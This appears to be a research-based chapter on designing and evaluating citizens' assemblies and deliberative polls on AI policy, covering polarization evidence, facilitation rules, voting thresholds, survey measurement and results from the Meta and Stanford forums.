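The best-known evidence that discussion can increase polarization comes from Colorado. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) recruited 63 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Residents of each city met separately, in small groups, to discuss global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative, and opinions within each group became more alike. The groups had no moderator and were trying to agree on a verdict.

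In 2012 researchers in Finland scored people's attitudes to immigration from 0 (most restrictive) to 14 and left out those near the middle. They randomly assigned the others to like-minded groups or to mixed groups with four people from each side. All 207 participants heard a factual briefing. In both kinds of group, trained moderators read out rules about respect and giving reasons, and stepped in if someone dominated or withdrew. People with restrictive views became more permissive, by 1.8 points in mixed groups and 0.67 in like-minded ones. Permissive people hardly moved in mixed groups and became slightly more permissive in like-minded ones.

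The control group makes this weaker evidence that good facilitation stops polarization. Its members only answered the surveys, yet the restrictive ones became 0.49 points more permissive and the permissive ones 0.51 points more restrictive, perhaps because extreme answers tend to be less extreme the second time. Relative to the control group, the restrictive like-minded groups barely moved, while the permissive ones moved more than half a point towards their own extreme. People with the strongest views against immigration had also been the most likely to stay away.

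*Discussions about the Swedish language in Finland* gives a cleaner test of facilitation, because all its groups were like-minded and only some had discussion rules and a facilitator. The groups without them tended to polarize, and the rules and facilitation reduced this tendency.

In the largest test, analysts checked for all three failures in 21 deliberative polls, with 372 small groups and 139 policy issues. They scored attitudes from 0 to 1 and compared each group before and after deliberation on each issue, which gave 2,601 cases. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be a group's average attitude before and after, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ the standard deviations, which measure how spread out its members' attitudes are.

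| Failure | Measure | Share of cases that showed it | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | *s*₁ − *s*₂ | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarization | *m*₂ − *m*₁ if the group started above 0.5, otherwise *m*₁ − *m*₂ | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination by men, the better educated or the better off | *m*₂ − *m*₁ if the advantaged members started above the group's average, otherwise *m*₁ − *m*₂ | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

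If social pressure were driving the changes, all three failures should appear in well over half the cases, but only convergence did, and only weakly. Members did change their opinions, with the typical answer moving by 0.20. People who run deliberative polls took part in this analysis. An average near zero can also hide some bad groups, so an organiser with five tables can't assume that all five will behave like the average.

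Goyal and colleagues analysed a 2023 deliberative poll on generative AI, run with Meta, in which 1,529 people took part and 1,094 served as controls. Disagreement fell on 40 of 44 questions. The median fall was 9.3%, but it was 5.8% among the controls, so more than half of the convergence might have happened without discussion. To see whether people had reconsidered their views or only moved closer together, the researchers checked whether the more favourable of any two participants was still the more favourable afterwards. On a typical question, about 66% of pairs kept their order, compared with 69% in the control group, which suggests some reconsideration, but not much.

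### Why the results differ

The Colorado groups differed from deliberative polls in at least four ways. They were like-minded, had no moderator, had no balanced briefing, and aimed at a group verdict instead of private answers. The Finnish experiments support like-mindedness and the lack of a moderator as explanations for polarization. There is also weak evidence that the lack of a briefing mattered, since among permissive people in like-minded groups, only those who had learned nothing new about immigration became more extreme. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, also found no general polarization in a large American experiment on fiscal policy that randomly assigned people to tables.

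The effect of requiring a group verdict is less clear. It may lead people to hide their doubts, but *Deliberation and Polarization* reports a laboratory experiment in which discussion consistently moved participants towards standards of fairness. The 216 participants divided real money between themselves and a refugee organisation, some under a unanimity rule and others under a rule that took the median. However, people dividing money have an obvious fair split to settle on, which people debating the pace of AI development lack. Organisers should not assume that the reassuring results from deliberative polls carry over to a citizens' assembly, which has to write a common text.

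Mixing the tables doesn't protect against every kind of drift, either. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) ran more than 500 mock juries and found that their awards were systematically higher than the median juror had wanted beforehand. They attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry" that makes it easier to argue persuasively for a higher award. AI safety discussions may have asymmetries too, since "you can't be too careful with everyone's life" and "patients die with every month of delay" are both hard to answer in a minute.

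A discussion can succeed even if some members move to more extreme positions. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, found that people whose views on immigration became more extreme did not differ in social background, thinking or emotion from those who became more moderate. A member who learns that some specialists put the risk of extinction at 20% may have good reason to want stricter rules. The facilitator's job is to get members' reasons heard without steering everyone to the middle.

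### Scoring an argument

The Discourse Quality Index, which researchers first developed for parliamentary debates, gives scores to what people say in a discussion. Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016), in *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, used a version with six parts:

- **Justification:** 0 for no reason, 1 for a loosely connected reason or a mere illustration, 2 for a reason that properly supports the conclusion, 3 for several such reasons in depth.
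- **Common good:** 0 for no mention of anyone's interests, 1 for the speaker's country, 2 for the European Union, 3 for the world.
- **Respect for others' arguments:** 0 for belittling them, 1 for ignoring them, 2 for taking them up neutrally, 3 for valuing them.
- **Respect for the people under discussion:** 0 for denigrating them, 1 for not mentioning them, 2 for a neutral mention, 3 for explicit respect.
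- **Questioning and story-telling:** 1 each if present.

Here is an invented exchange about whether AI systems should need approval before release. Tom says the government should stay out because it ruins everything it touches. Amira answers that he has a good point about delay, since her bakery once waited eight months for a permit. She still wants approval for the most capable systems, because a company that finds a danger in its own product stands to lose money and so has a motive not to look hard. She adds that if criminals steal a dangerous model, nobody can recall it, so people all over the world would bear a risk they never agreed to. Joan asks her how long approval would take and who would pay for it.

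| Part of the index | Tom | Amira | Joan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Common good | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Respect for others' arguments | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Respect for people who may be harmed | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Questioning | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Story-telling | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The index measures the form of an argument, so Amira would score just as well if her claims were false. Joan gets 0 for justification, although her question may be exactly what the group needs. For this reason, Gerber and colleagues judged each participant by their best performance on each part of the index over a whole discussion.

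Researchers coded 944 speeches on migration from 13 of the 25 groups at EuroPolis, a deliberative poll that brought 348 people from across the EU to Brussels in 2009. One participant in ten met the high standard on all six parts of the coding scheme at least once. Women did as well as men, but working-class participants scored lower, and those from Central and Eastern Europe gave no justification that scored a 3. People with low scores were also somewhat more likely to say they had held back thoughts for fear of how others would react.

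That seems to conflict with the finding that advantaged members rarely dominate deliberative polls. Both can be true, because someone who stays silent in a deliberative poll still fills in a private questionnaire that counts as much as anyone's. In an assembly, someone who stays silent has no influence on the text that the fluent members draft.

### Whether better arguments move opinions

In EuroPolis, participants changed their opinions on immigration more in groups where people justified their views better. Justification quality did not predict the direction of the change, which makes sense, since either side can argue well. The most skilled speakers did not pull others towards their own starting views. These results are encouraging, but they come from 13 groups.

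Goyal and colleagues had more data, from 617 participants in a 2021 deliberative poll at American colleges and universities. They used an AI model to code 6,232 statements on political, climate and economic reforms. The strongest predictor of a group's change of opinion was the average support speakers expressed for a proposal, scored from 0 (against) to 2 (for). A half-point rise in that average went with a shift of about 0.8 points on an 11-point opinion scale. Where justification scored one point above average on its five-point scale, that shift was about 1.0 points. New arguments made no detectable difference.

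So reasons seem to matter, but the balance of opinion among the speakers matters more. Even people who said nothing on a topic tended to shift towards the speakers' views. The causation may also run the other way, with members already persuaded by the briefing then speaking in favour. And "justification" here meant giving examples or anecdotes, which the Discourse Quality Index would score as weak if nothing else supported the conclusion. These data therefore can't distinguish a group that follows good reasoning from one that follows a good story. A facilitator should make sure that the case for an unpopular option gets a full hearing, even if only one person supports it.

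### A plan for the sessions

The following plan assumes 40 members at five tables of eight.

| Step | Failure it should prevent | What a facilitator sees if it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone writes down a view, a reason for it and the best reason against it before anyone speaks | Conformity, and polarization from unspoken counterarguments | The cards contain a dozen reasons but the talk covers two |
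| Everyone gets a minute in an opening round, and afterwards whoever has spoken least goes first | Domination | One person takes over a quarter of the time, or someone is silent for two topics running |
| Members change tables each session | Polarization within a table that has grown loyal to one view | People say "our table thinks", or drift back to the same neighbours |
| Each table agrees its questions to witnesses | Domination of the questioning by a few members or one side | Questions turn into speeches, or all of them attack one witness |
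| Members vote by secret ballot | Conformity at the moment of decision | People compare papers or wait to see what a neighbour marks |
| Opponents of a recommendation write their own statement | Conformity for the sake of a united text | The vote splits but no statement appears, or opponents don't recognise their view in it |

The facilitator should read the cards aloud without names, so that members don't need courage to raise an objection. Members who find writing hard should be able to dictate their cards, or the exercise will favour the same people as open discussion does.

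A time limit alone won't get everyone to speak. On Stanford's online platform, software runs a queue and gives each speaker up to 45 seconds, yet in the college poll an average of 28% of participants said nothing on a given topic. This is why everyone must be asked to speak in the opening round, though anyone may pass. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses an AI mediator that drafts statements of common ground but does not manage speaking time. Personal stories should count as contributions. In EuroPolis, the people who gave the most sophisticated reasons also told stories, so banning stories would not raise the standard of reasoning.

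Changing tables lets a committed campaigner reach more people. With random seating over four sessions, each member, including the campaigner, meets about 21 of the other 39 instead of seven. This drawback would outweigh the benefit of mixing if the campaigner faced no opposition, so organisers should use the questionnaires from before the lottery to seat people with different views together. They should also avoid leaving a dissenter alone. In Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity in the 1950s, people gave in to an obviously wrong majority far less often when they had one ally. If five of the 40 members want a halt, it may be better to seat them in twos and threes and move them around than to put one at each table.

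In Stanford's polls, groups draft, edit and rank their questions to the experts. Ranking by majority tends to push down questions that would embarrass the majority, so each group should reserve one question for whoever disagrees with the rest.

Facilitators can cause failures by nodding at some speakers or by making a discussion sound tidier than it was. They should have no stake in AI policy, and they should change tables too. A member should write the summary, and the facilitator should ask those who disagreed whether it is fair. Facilitators should also avoid a show of hands before the final vote, because people who have publicly declared a side find it harder to switch. Members can discuss what a rule would do, and whether that would be good, without declaring a side.

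### Voting rules

A secret ballot also helps show whether members spoke openly in the discussion. If every table reported agreement and the ballot splits 22 to 18, members had been hiding their doubts, and the organisers should reopen the question before they publish anything. They should count all 40 ballots together, because a count by table could reveal how individuals voted.

The number of votes needed to pass a recommendation matters as much as secrecy. With 40 members, a simple majority takes 21 votes and an 80% rule takes 32. Four members of an organised movement would need 16 allies to block a proposal under a simple majority, but only five under the 80% rule. A high threshold also favours whatever happens if nothing passes. If 26 members want some limit on frontier AI and 14 want none, the 80% rule produces no recommendation, and companies carry on as before. Requiring unanimity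 is worse still, since it gives every member a veto and gives the others a reason to pressure the last holdout.

An assembly on AI should pass recommendations by simple majority, publish the exact count for each one, and mark those that reached 80% as having broad support. Legislators can then tell a recommendation that got 21 votes from one that got 38. Any four members who voted against a recommendation should have the right to publish a dissent of perhaps 150 words beside it. Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, in which panels study a proposed law before the public votes on it, has similarly given voters arguments on both sides.

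### False claims and disruptive members

Suppose a member keeps saying that federal law already requires AI companies to get permission before they release a model. No such law exists, but a facilitator who corrects the member becomes a participant in the argument. It is better to write the claim on a board, ask what would settle it, and pass it to the information officers, who should give every table a written answer by the next session. If the member repeats the claim, the facilitator can point to the answer and move on.

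Organisers shouldn't wait for the group to correct a factual mistake. In the Finnish immigration experiment, participants' share of correct answers to factual questions rose from 43% to 63%. But the gains came on questions that the briefing had covered, and hours of discussion did little to improve answers to the others.

This procedure is only for claims that someone can check. "AI will probably kill us all" and "the danger is science fiction" are forecasts on which specialists disagree, and a facilitator who corrects either one is taking sides. The facilitator should instead ask for the reason behind the forecast and then for the best reply to it. Before the final vote, the oversight committee should also check the factual statements in the draft, in case a false one went unchallenged.

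A disruptive member keeps others from taking part, for example by interrupting, insulting or filming them. A member who says that the question is biased or the witnesses are useless is dissenting, and may be right. Facilitators under time pressure can easily confuse the two, so they should ask themselves whether they would act against the same behaviour from a member who agreed with the majority.

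The facilitator should first speak privately with the member at the next break, since a public rebuke encourages the member to perform for the group. If that fails, the member can move to another table with a more experienced facilitator. Exclusion is a last resort. The chair of the oversight committee, not the sponsor, should decide on it after hearing the member, because a sponsor with that power could remove critics. The final report should state how many members the chair excluded and why, without naming them. If the evidence sessions are over, their seats should stay empty, because replacements would vote without having heard the witnesses.

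## Measuring whether participants reached informed judgments

A final vote shows what members want when the discussion ends, but not whether they understood the options, whether any change of mind came from the event or from that week's news, or whether their choices follow from their reasons. To find out, organisers need to survey members before the first session and after the last, along with similar people who never attended.

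### The same questions twice

A citizens' assembly can survey participants before and after deliberation, as a deliberative poll does. The wording has to be identical both times, or a difference in answers could be due to the wording rather than a change of opinion.

Each questionnaire also needs a code that links a person's two sets of answers. Without it, researchers can't tell how many people changed their minds. If support for approval before release goes from 50% to 52%, perhaps 2% of members switched to yes, or perhaps 26% switched to yes and 24% switched to no, meaning half the members changed sides.

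A large change of opinion does not by itself show good deliberation. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) points out that group polarization changes opinions too. A member who hears the best case against a halt and still wants one may have thought hard about it, but the data will show no change.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Suppose support for approval before release rises from 50% to 62% among the members of a deliberative poll. In the same two weeks an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, and support in a control group, whose members only answer the questionnaires, rises from 50% to 54%. The deliberators moved 12 points and the controls moved 4, so analysts credit 8 points to the deliberation:

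(62 − 50) − (54 − 50) = 8.

This calculation, called difference-in-differences, also removes the effect of answering the same questions twice, because both groups did so. The groups can start at different levels, but the estimate is accurate only if both would have moved by the same amount had nobody deliberated. If the deliberators follow AI news more closely, the hospital story might have moved them by 7 points even without deliberating, and the true effect would be 5.

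The best protection against self-selection is to ask people whether they would attend and then choose at random whom to invite, but many of those invited don't come. For the 2023 forum on generative AI that Meta ran with Fishkin's Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford, the polling firm YouGov found 5,476 interested people in four countries. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 39% of those invited took part, while 74% of the control group completed the second survey. People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots are probably more interested in the subject than people who complete a survey.

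Organisers can largely correct for this by sending the second questionnaire to the no-shows as well. In the example, suppose 39% of the invited people attend and move 12 points, 7 of which they would have moved anyway, while the less interested no-shows move only 2. The invited group as a whole then moves about 5.9 points, which is 1.9 more than the controls. Since the event could affect only the 39% who came, analysts divide 1.9 by 0.39 and get roughly 5, the true effect. This works if the invitation itself changed nobody's mind. The 2023 forum sent its second survey only to those who attended and to the controls, so analysts cannot correct its results this way.

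A control group also can't show which part of the event changed participants' views. For that, organisers need another group that reads the briefing at home and never meets. If support rises by 4 points in the control group, 9 in the reading group and 12 among the deliberators, the briefing accounts for 5 points, and the discussion and expert sessions account for 3. When the briefing causes most of the change, the oversight committee should concentrate on it, because a sponsor who wants to influence the result will do the same.

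### Testing what people know

Knowledge questions need answers that the opposing sides accept. For a deliberation on frontier AI, a questionnaire could ask:

- whether federal law requires companies to get permission before they release a new model (it doesn't);
- whether engineers can read a model's rules to predict what it will do in a new situation (they can't);
- which dangers approval before release would leave uncovered (those inside the company before release);
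- which of four sentences a supporter of a halt would accept as their main reason, and the same for someone who wants no new limits.

The chance of extinction doesn't belong on the list, because specialists disagree about it. Members could still say roughly what each group of forecasters estimated.

Guessing inflates the scores. If a question has four answers and everyone who doesn't know the right one picks at random, a group in which a share *k* knows it will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 40% then means 20% know the answer, and a score of 55% means 40% do. A "don't know" option reduces guessing but does not eliminate it.

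The briefing contained the answers to all five questions put to participants in the 2023 forum. The table gives the percentage who answered correctly before and after.

| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A way of using AI chatbots | 40 → 45 | 40 → 45 | 60 → 63 | 69 → 76 |
| Challenges of using them | 23 → 26 | 31 → 43 | 33 → 47 | 51 → 63 |
| How they work | 38 → 37 | 44 → 49 | 41 → 47 | 30 → 37 |
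| What "hallucinations" are | 25 → 33 | 40 → 60 | 29 → 46 | 34 → 50 |
| What data language models train on | 23 → 27 | 28 → 41 | 13 → 21 | 20 → 24 |

Participants learned something almost everywhere, but after a weekend of rating rules for chatbots, three-quarters of the Americans still couldn't say what data a language model trains on, and nearly two-thirds couldn't pick out a correct description of how a chatbot works. Someone can judge whether a chatbot should reveal that it is a machine without knowing about training data. Not knowing this would matter much more when the topic is frontier AI, because the case for caution depends on how developers make the systems.

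The gains may also be smaller than they look, because they cover only participants. Some people in the control group probably also learned what a hallucination was that autumn, from the news or by looking it up after the first survey. On questions with a single right answer, Chang and colleagues found that correct answers rose as "don't know" answers fell. People therefore seem to have filled gaps in their knowledge more often than they gave up false beliefs, which may be harder to correct in an AI safety briefing.

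Asking people how much they think they know is easier than testing what they know, but less useful. In a Norwegian poll on AI in public services, participants' ratings of their own knowledge of AI rose by 0.39 points on a five-point scale, while the control group's barely changed. This is good evidence that participants felt better informed, but a persuasive, one-sided lecture could have produced the same feeling.

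### Whether reasons and choices fit together

A member can pass every factual question and still hold policy views that have little to do with their reasons. Niemeyer and colleagues developed the Deliberative Reason Index to detect this. It tests whether people who share reasons also share policy preferences, and it works as follows:

1. Each member privately arranges 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree". On AI these might include "Companies cut corners on safety when a rival is close behind" and "Every month of delay costs patients' lives".
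2. Each member ranks a few policy options, such as no new limits, approval before release, a limit on growth and a twelve-month halt.
3. For every pair of members, analysts calculate two correlations. One, *r*, measures how alike their views on the statements are, and the other, *q*, how alike their rankings of the options are. Both run from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).
4. If reasons and choices fit together, *r* and *q* should be about equal. The pair's distance from that ideal is |*r* − *q*| / √2. Analysts average the distances and rescale them so that a higher score is better. Random answers score around 0, and most groups score between 0 and 1.

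Say Ana and Ben agree on most statements (*r* = 0.7) but rank the policies differently (*q* = −0.2). Their distance is 0.64, which is large and suggests that at least one of them hasn't connected their reasons to their choice. Carla and Dev disagree equally about the statements and the policies (*r* = *q* = −0.4), so their distance is zero. The index therefore doesn't reward consensus, which is its main advantage over counting how many members end up agreeing.

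The most striking result comes from a citizens' jury on a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. The score for the twelve jurors, who form 66 pairs, rose from −0.07 to 0.49. They had agreed on many of the underlying considerations from the start, but misleading claims by both environmental and development interests had divided them over what to do about the road. AI policy may be in a similar state if people who share most of their worries support opposing slogans.

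The score rose in 16 of the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues examined, by 0.113 on average. In a Swedish study, Uppsala Speaks, it rose in both deliberating groups but not in the control group. However, that control group had only 39 people, and the analysis of the 19 forums covered only 387 of their 722 participants. If the more thoughtful participants were more willing to sort 30 statements twice, the index overstates how well the forums did.

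The start of a forum made the biggest difference. Groups did better when members worked out their own rules for the discussion instead of receiving them from the organisers, especially on complex subjects. More days did not help. On the most complex subjects, forums with a direct influence on policy tended to do worse, perhaps because members started to bargain and campaign. Frontier AI would be among the most complex subjects for an assembly, and a firm promise of a reply would raise the stakes. This is a reason to spend the first morning on the members' own rules, while still keeping the promise.

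The index can also rise because dissenters leave and the remaining group is more coherent. In one forum on climate change, committed sceptics behaved strategically while decision-makers were present, and left when they realised they would not prevail. The score of those who remained rose. Organisers should always publish the number who left, and what those people thought at the start, next to the score.

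Whoever writes the statements also has some power over the result. If no statement mentions losing control of AI, members can ignore the subject and still score well. Niemeyer and colleagues accept that members might also raise their score by adopting an expert's framework without noticing, but think this unlikely where speakers hold diverse views. That reassurance doesn't apply to an assembly with one-sided speakers. The opponents who sign the briefing should also agree on the list of statements.

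### What the polls on AI found

The 2023 forum, on principles for chatbots, has the most detailed controlled results. The figures below show how much more the participants' average rating of a proposal changed than the controls' did, on a scale up to 10. An asterisk marks a result that would occur less than one time in 20 if the forum had no effect.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
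|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |
| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling the user | −0.52* | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.42 |
| Make them as humanlike as possible if the user knows | +0.24 | +0.30 | +0.70* | −0.30 |
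| Take information mainly from the user's national organisations | +0.30 | +1.01* | +0.13 | +0.39 |

The top two rows are convincing. In all four countries, deliberation made people less willing to let chatbots use their past conversations secretly and more willing to allow it openly, with a right to delete. Four separate samples are unlikely to show the same pattern by chance, and it makes sense that people who have discussed the matter would distinguish more sharply between secret and open use.

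Elsewhere the evidence is thinner. Chang and colleagues compared 36 proposals in each of four countries, and 30 of the 144 comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level. If the forum had changed nothing, about seven would have been significant by chance. So there were real effects, but some of the 30 are probably flukes. In the United States only four of the 36 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in ten if the comparisons were independent.

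The largest German effect is also suspect, because the German participants already rated national organisations as a source 0.7 points lower than the controls did before the forum. When two groups start that far apart by chance, they tend to drift back together, and difference-in-differences counts the drift as an effect of deliberation. An organiser can limit both problems by naming the few most important questions in advance and publishing the starting gap next to every result.

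The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact also rose, from 50% to 54% in the United States and from 66% to 75% in Spain. The share who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose by 7 to 12 points, which Chang and colleagues attribute to the deliberations. Curiosity about the subject may well have led people to try a chatbot, but chatbots were also spreading quickly in 2023, and these tables cover only participants. A control group's figures would help separate the two effects.

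Meta's next forum, in October 2024, asked about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey how AI agents should interact with them and personalise their services. About 1,000 people served as controls. According to CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford centre that houses Fishkin's lab, participants wanted to actively choose what an agent remembers and disliked agents that complete tasks without telling them. They became less likely to agree that proactive agents are intrusive. Afterwards they understood some facts about AI better but still found technical matters such as hallucinations difficult. In Turkey, the share who had used AI rose from nearly 70% to 84%.

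Participants in the Norwegian poll, reported in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024), considered questions closer to government policy. They were asked whether the authorities should use AI to help settle refugees, to choose which people on sick leave to call to a meeting about returning to work, and to decide on parole. The poll took place in June and September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, with 118 deliberators and 89 controls. On a seven-point scale with 4 as the neutral middle, the deliberators' average support for AI in parole decisions rose from 3.58 to 4.49, while the controls' slipped from 3.49 to 3.42. On average, the deliberators moved from mild opposition to mild support, a gain of almost a full point relative to the controls. The effects on the other two uses were nearly as large.

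The sample behind these effects overrepresented people with higher education. Arnesen and colleagues drew 24,001 Norwegians at random and ended up with 207 participants, 61% of whom had higher education, compared with 37% of those drawn. Weighting the results by age, sex and county made almost no difference, but the weights did not cover education.

In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which can make purchases or bookings for a user. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants were happy to give agents low-risk tasks and wary of medical and financial ones, but became more open to those if the agent had to ask for approval before finalising anything. It does not compare these results with a control group's, so it is hard to know whether the deliberation produced that openness or people would have said the same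 in an ordinary survey that mentioned the safeguard.

### How much a poll of 202 people can show

In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held a poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI Act. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the country with 273 controls, and 52 participants from Colorado with 67 controls. The participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumers' rights, and the legal duties of companies that develop or use AI systems.

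Groups of this size can detect only large effects. Suppose analysts compare the share of participants who support a proposal at the end with the share of controls who do, and both are near 50%. The margin of error, in percentage points, is

1.96 × √(0.25/202 + 0.25/273) × 100 ≈ 9.

The same formula gives a margin of 18 points for Colorado. The 8-point effect in the earlier example would be indistinguishable from chance in the national sample, and it is less than half the margin in Colorado. A comparison of the two effects, to see whether Coloradans respond differently from other Americans, has a margin of about 20 points.

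Before-and-after data can reduce the margin of error, because much of the variation in a single survey comes from lasting differences between people. Someone who distrusts all regulation will probably say no both times, and subtracting their first answer from their second removes that distrust from the calculation. The reduction depends on the correlation ρ between people's answers before and after. Comparing the two groups' changes multiplies the margin by √(2(1 − ρ)). A better method uses each person's first answer to predict their second and compares how far the two groups' actual answers differ from the predictions, which multiplies the margin by √(1 − ρ²).

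| Correlation between first and second answers | National margin, comparing changes | National margin, adjusting for first answers | Colorado margin, comparing changes | Colorado margin, adjusting for first answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.8 | 8.7 | 21.4 | 17.3 |
| 0.5 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 18.1 | 15.7 |
| 0.8 | 5.8 | 5.5 | 11.5 | 10.9 |

The national sample could detect an 8-point effect if the correlation between first and second answers were 0.8. At a correlation of 0.3, subtracting the first answer from the second is worse than ignoring the first survey, because it combines the noise of two unreliable answers. People's opinions on unfamiliar questions tend to be unstable, so the lower rows of the table may be optimistic for AI policy. In samples of a reasonable size, adjusting for first answers never does worse than either method, and organisers should prefer it when invitations were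 assigned at random.

People in the same small group hear the same arguments, so ten of them provide less information than ten people from different groups. If final answers correlate at only 0.05 within groups of ten, the national margin of error rises from about 9 points to about 10. Averaging ratings on a scale, as the Meta forums did, recovers some precision, because a move from 2 to 4 counts even though the person still opposes the proposal.

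To bring the simple margin down to 5 points, an organiser would need about 770 people in each group. Adjusting for first answers with a correlation of 0.8 reduces that to about 280. A state that wants to know what its residents think after deliberation should therefore recruit several hundred of them rather than rely on 52.

The Colorado poll is also limited by its subject. Like the law, it covered systems that make predictions about people, not generative AI, let alone frontier AI. The law has since changed. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes how a federal lawsuit led to a stay of enforcement, and how the working group's proposal became the basis for a narrower law. Participants' views on who should be responsible for a harmful decision may still be useful, but ratings of particular clauses quickly become outdated.

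### Who paid, and who chose the subject

Meta chose the countries for the 2023 forum, all of which have many Meta users. An advisory committee vetted the briefing, and Stanford's lab directed the design. Despite these safeguards, the agenda stayed close to Meta's products. The question at the 2024 forum was how AI agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences", which assumes that they should provide them. Participants supported personalisation on condition that users had control. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that the public in the five countries broadly supports "a vision for personalized AI". It also mentions "personal superintelligence" on the horizon, although participants had not been asked whether they wanted superintelligence.

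Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in the 2025 forum on agents. With six companies involved, it is harder for any one to steer the event towards its own product, but all six have an interest in people using agents. Outside organisations, including the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing. The lab announced the forum as a collaboration without saying who paid for it, and it names no funder on its page about the Colorado poll either. Any report on a deliberation about AI should name the funders on its first page.

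A control group can't show whether a briefing was slanted, but a comparison with Norway helps a little. The Research Council of Norway funded that project, according to *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?*, a page from NORCE, the research centre that hosted it, and its participants also became more favourable to AI. Members of the Belgian and Swiss assemblies did too, so company money can't be the whole explanation. But Fishkin and his colleague Alice Siu worked on both the Norwegian project and the Meta forums, and all these events dealt with useful applications that people could picture. The results are weak evidence of how the public would respond to a balanced briefing on systems that might escape control.

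Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* says that Meta is supporting independent researchers who will evaluate the data, and that it will publish more about what it does with the results. This makes the forums easier to check because outsiders can look for slant in the data, though they can't recover answers to questions participants were never asked.

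### Measuring a deliberation on catastrophic risk

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists projects on chatbots, agents and, in Taiwan, using AI to protect the integrity of information, but none on catastrophic risk. The controlled evidence from these polls therefore concerns AI as a product or an administrative tool. A government that wants to know how informed citizens would judge a halt, or a requirement for approval before release, would need to collect new evidence.

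An assembly that selects its members by lottery can add a control group at little cost, because the volunteers who weren't selected already provide most of one. Belgium's panel had 1,170 volunteers for 60 seats, and the other 1,110 had also been willing to give up three weekends. If the organisers had sent them the same two questionnaires that the participants received, they could have estimated how much of the rise in trust in AI came from the panel. Because quotas gave some volunteers a better chance of a seat than others, analysts would have to weight the answers to account for those chances, which a modern selection algorithm can supply.

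If 300 of the volunteers who were not selected had answered both times, the margin of error for comparing them with the 60 members would have been about 14 percentage points, or 8 after adjusting for first answers, if first and second answers had a correlation of 0.8. That is too wide to detect a small shift. But average trust in AI in the Belgian panel rose by 1.2 points on a five-point scale, and a control group of that size could easily have shown whether the panel caused such a large change.

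## Whether the judgments last

A legislature may act on a deliberation a year or more after the final vote. By then the deliberation's members may have drifted back to their old opinions, or someone may have talked them out of their new ones. AI may also have changed so much that their vote no longer applies. A judgment is fully stable if it persists for months, withstands reframing and counter-argument, and still applies when the facts change. A judgment may meet only some of these conditions, and even a very persistent one may not be well informed. For example, a member might want a halt to AI development whatever happened.

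### Opinions months later

The best evidence on whether the judgments last comes from America in One Room, a deliberative poll that brought 523 registered voters to a Dallas hotel for a long weekend in September 2019. They discussed the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy, while a control group of 844 only answered questionnaires. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed both groups until after the November 2020 presidential election.

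Republicans and Democrats started far apart on 26 of the proposals, and over the weekend they moved significantly closer on 20 of them. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), an account by the research team, reports, for example, that Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 66% to 34% and Democratic support for a $15 minimum wage fell from 83% to 59%. Ten months later, participants' overall scores on the 26 proposals had moved most of the way back, and the remaining change was no longer distinguishable from the control group's.

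Feelings about the other party mostly reverted too, according to PolicyEd. Advocates sometimes cite the experiment for the opposite conclusion. For example, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite it as evidence that deliberation reduces hostility between political camps "with persistent effects".

Participants' interest in politics lasted much better. They were more likely than the controls to follow the campaign, to know which party held each chamber of Congress and to think their opinions worth listening to. In October 2020 they favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 points, compared with 3.8 in the control group, a difference of about 12 points in Biden's share of the vote. In the researchers' model, the shift in policy views over the weekend accounts for only about 2 of those 12 points, so most of the gap remains unexplained. People willing to spend a weekend in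 Dallas may also have differed from the controls in ways that nobody measured.

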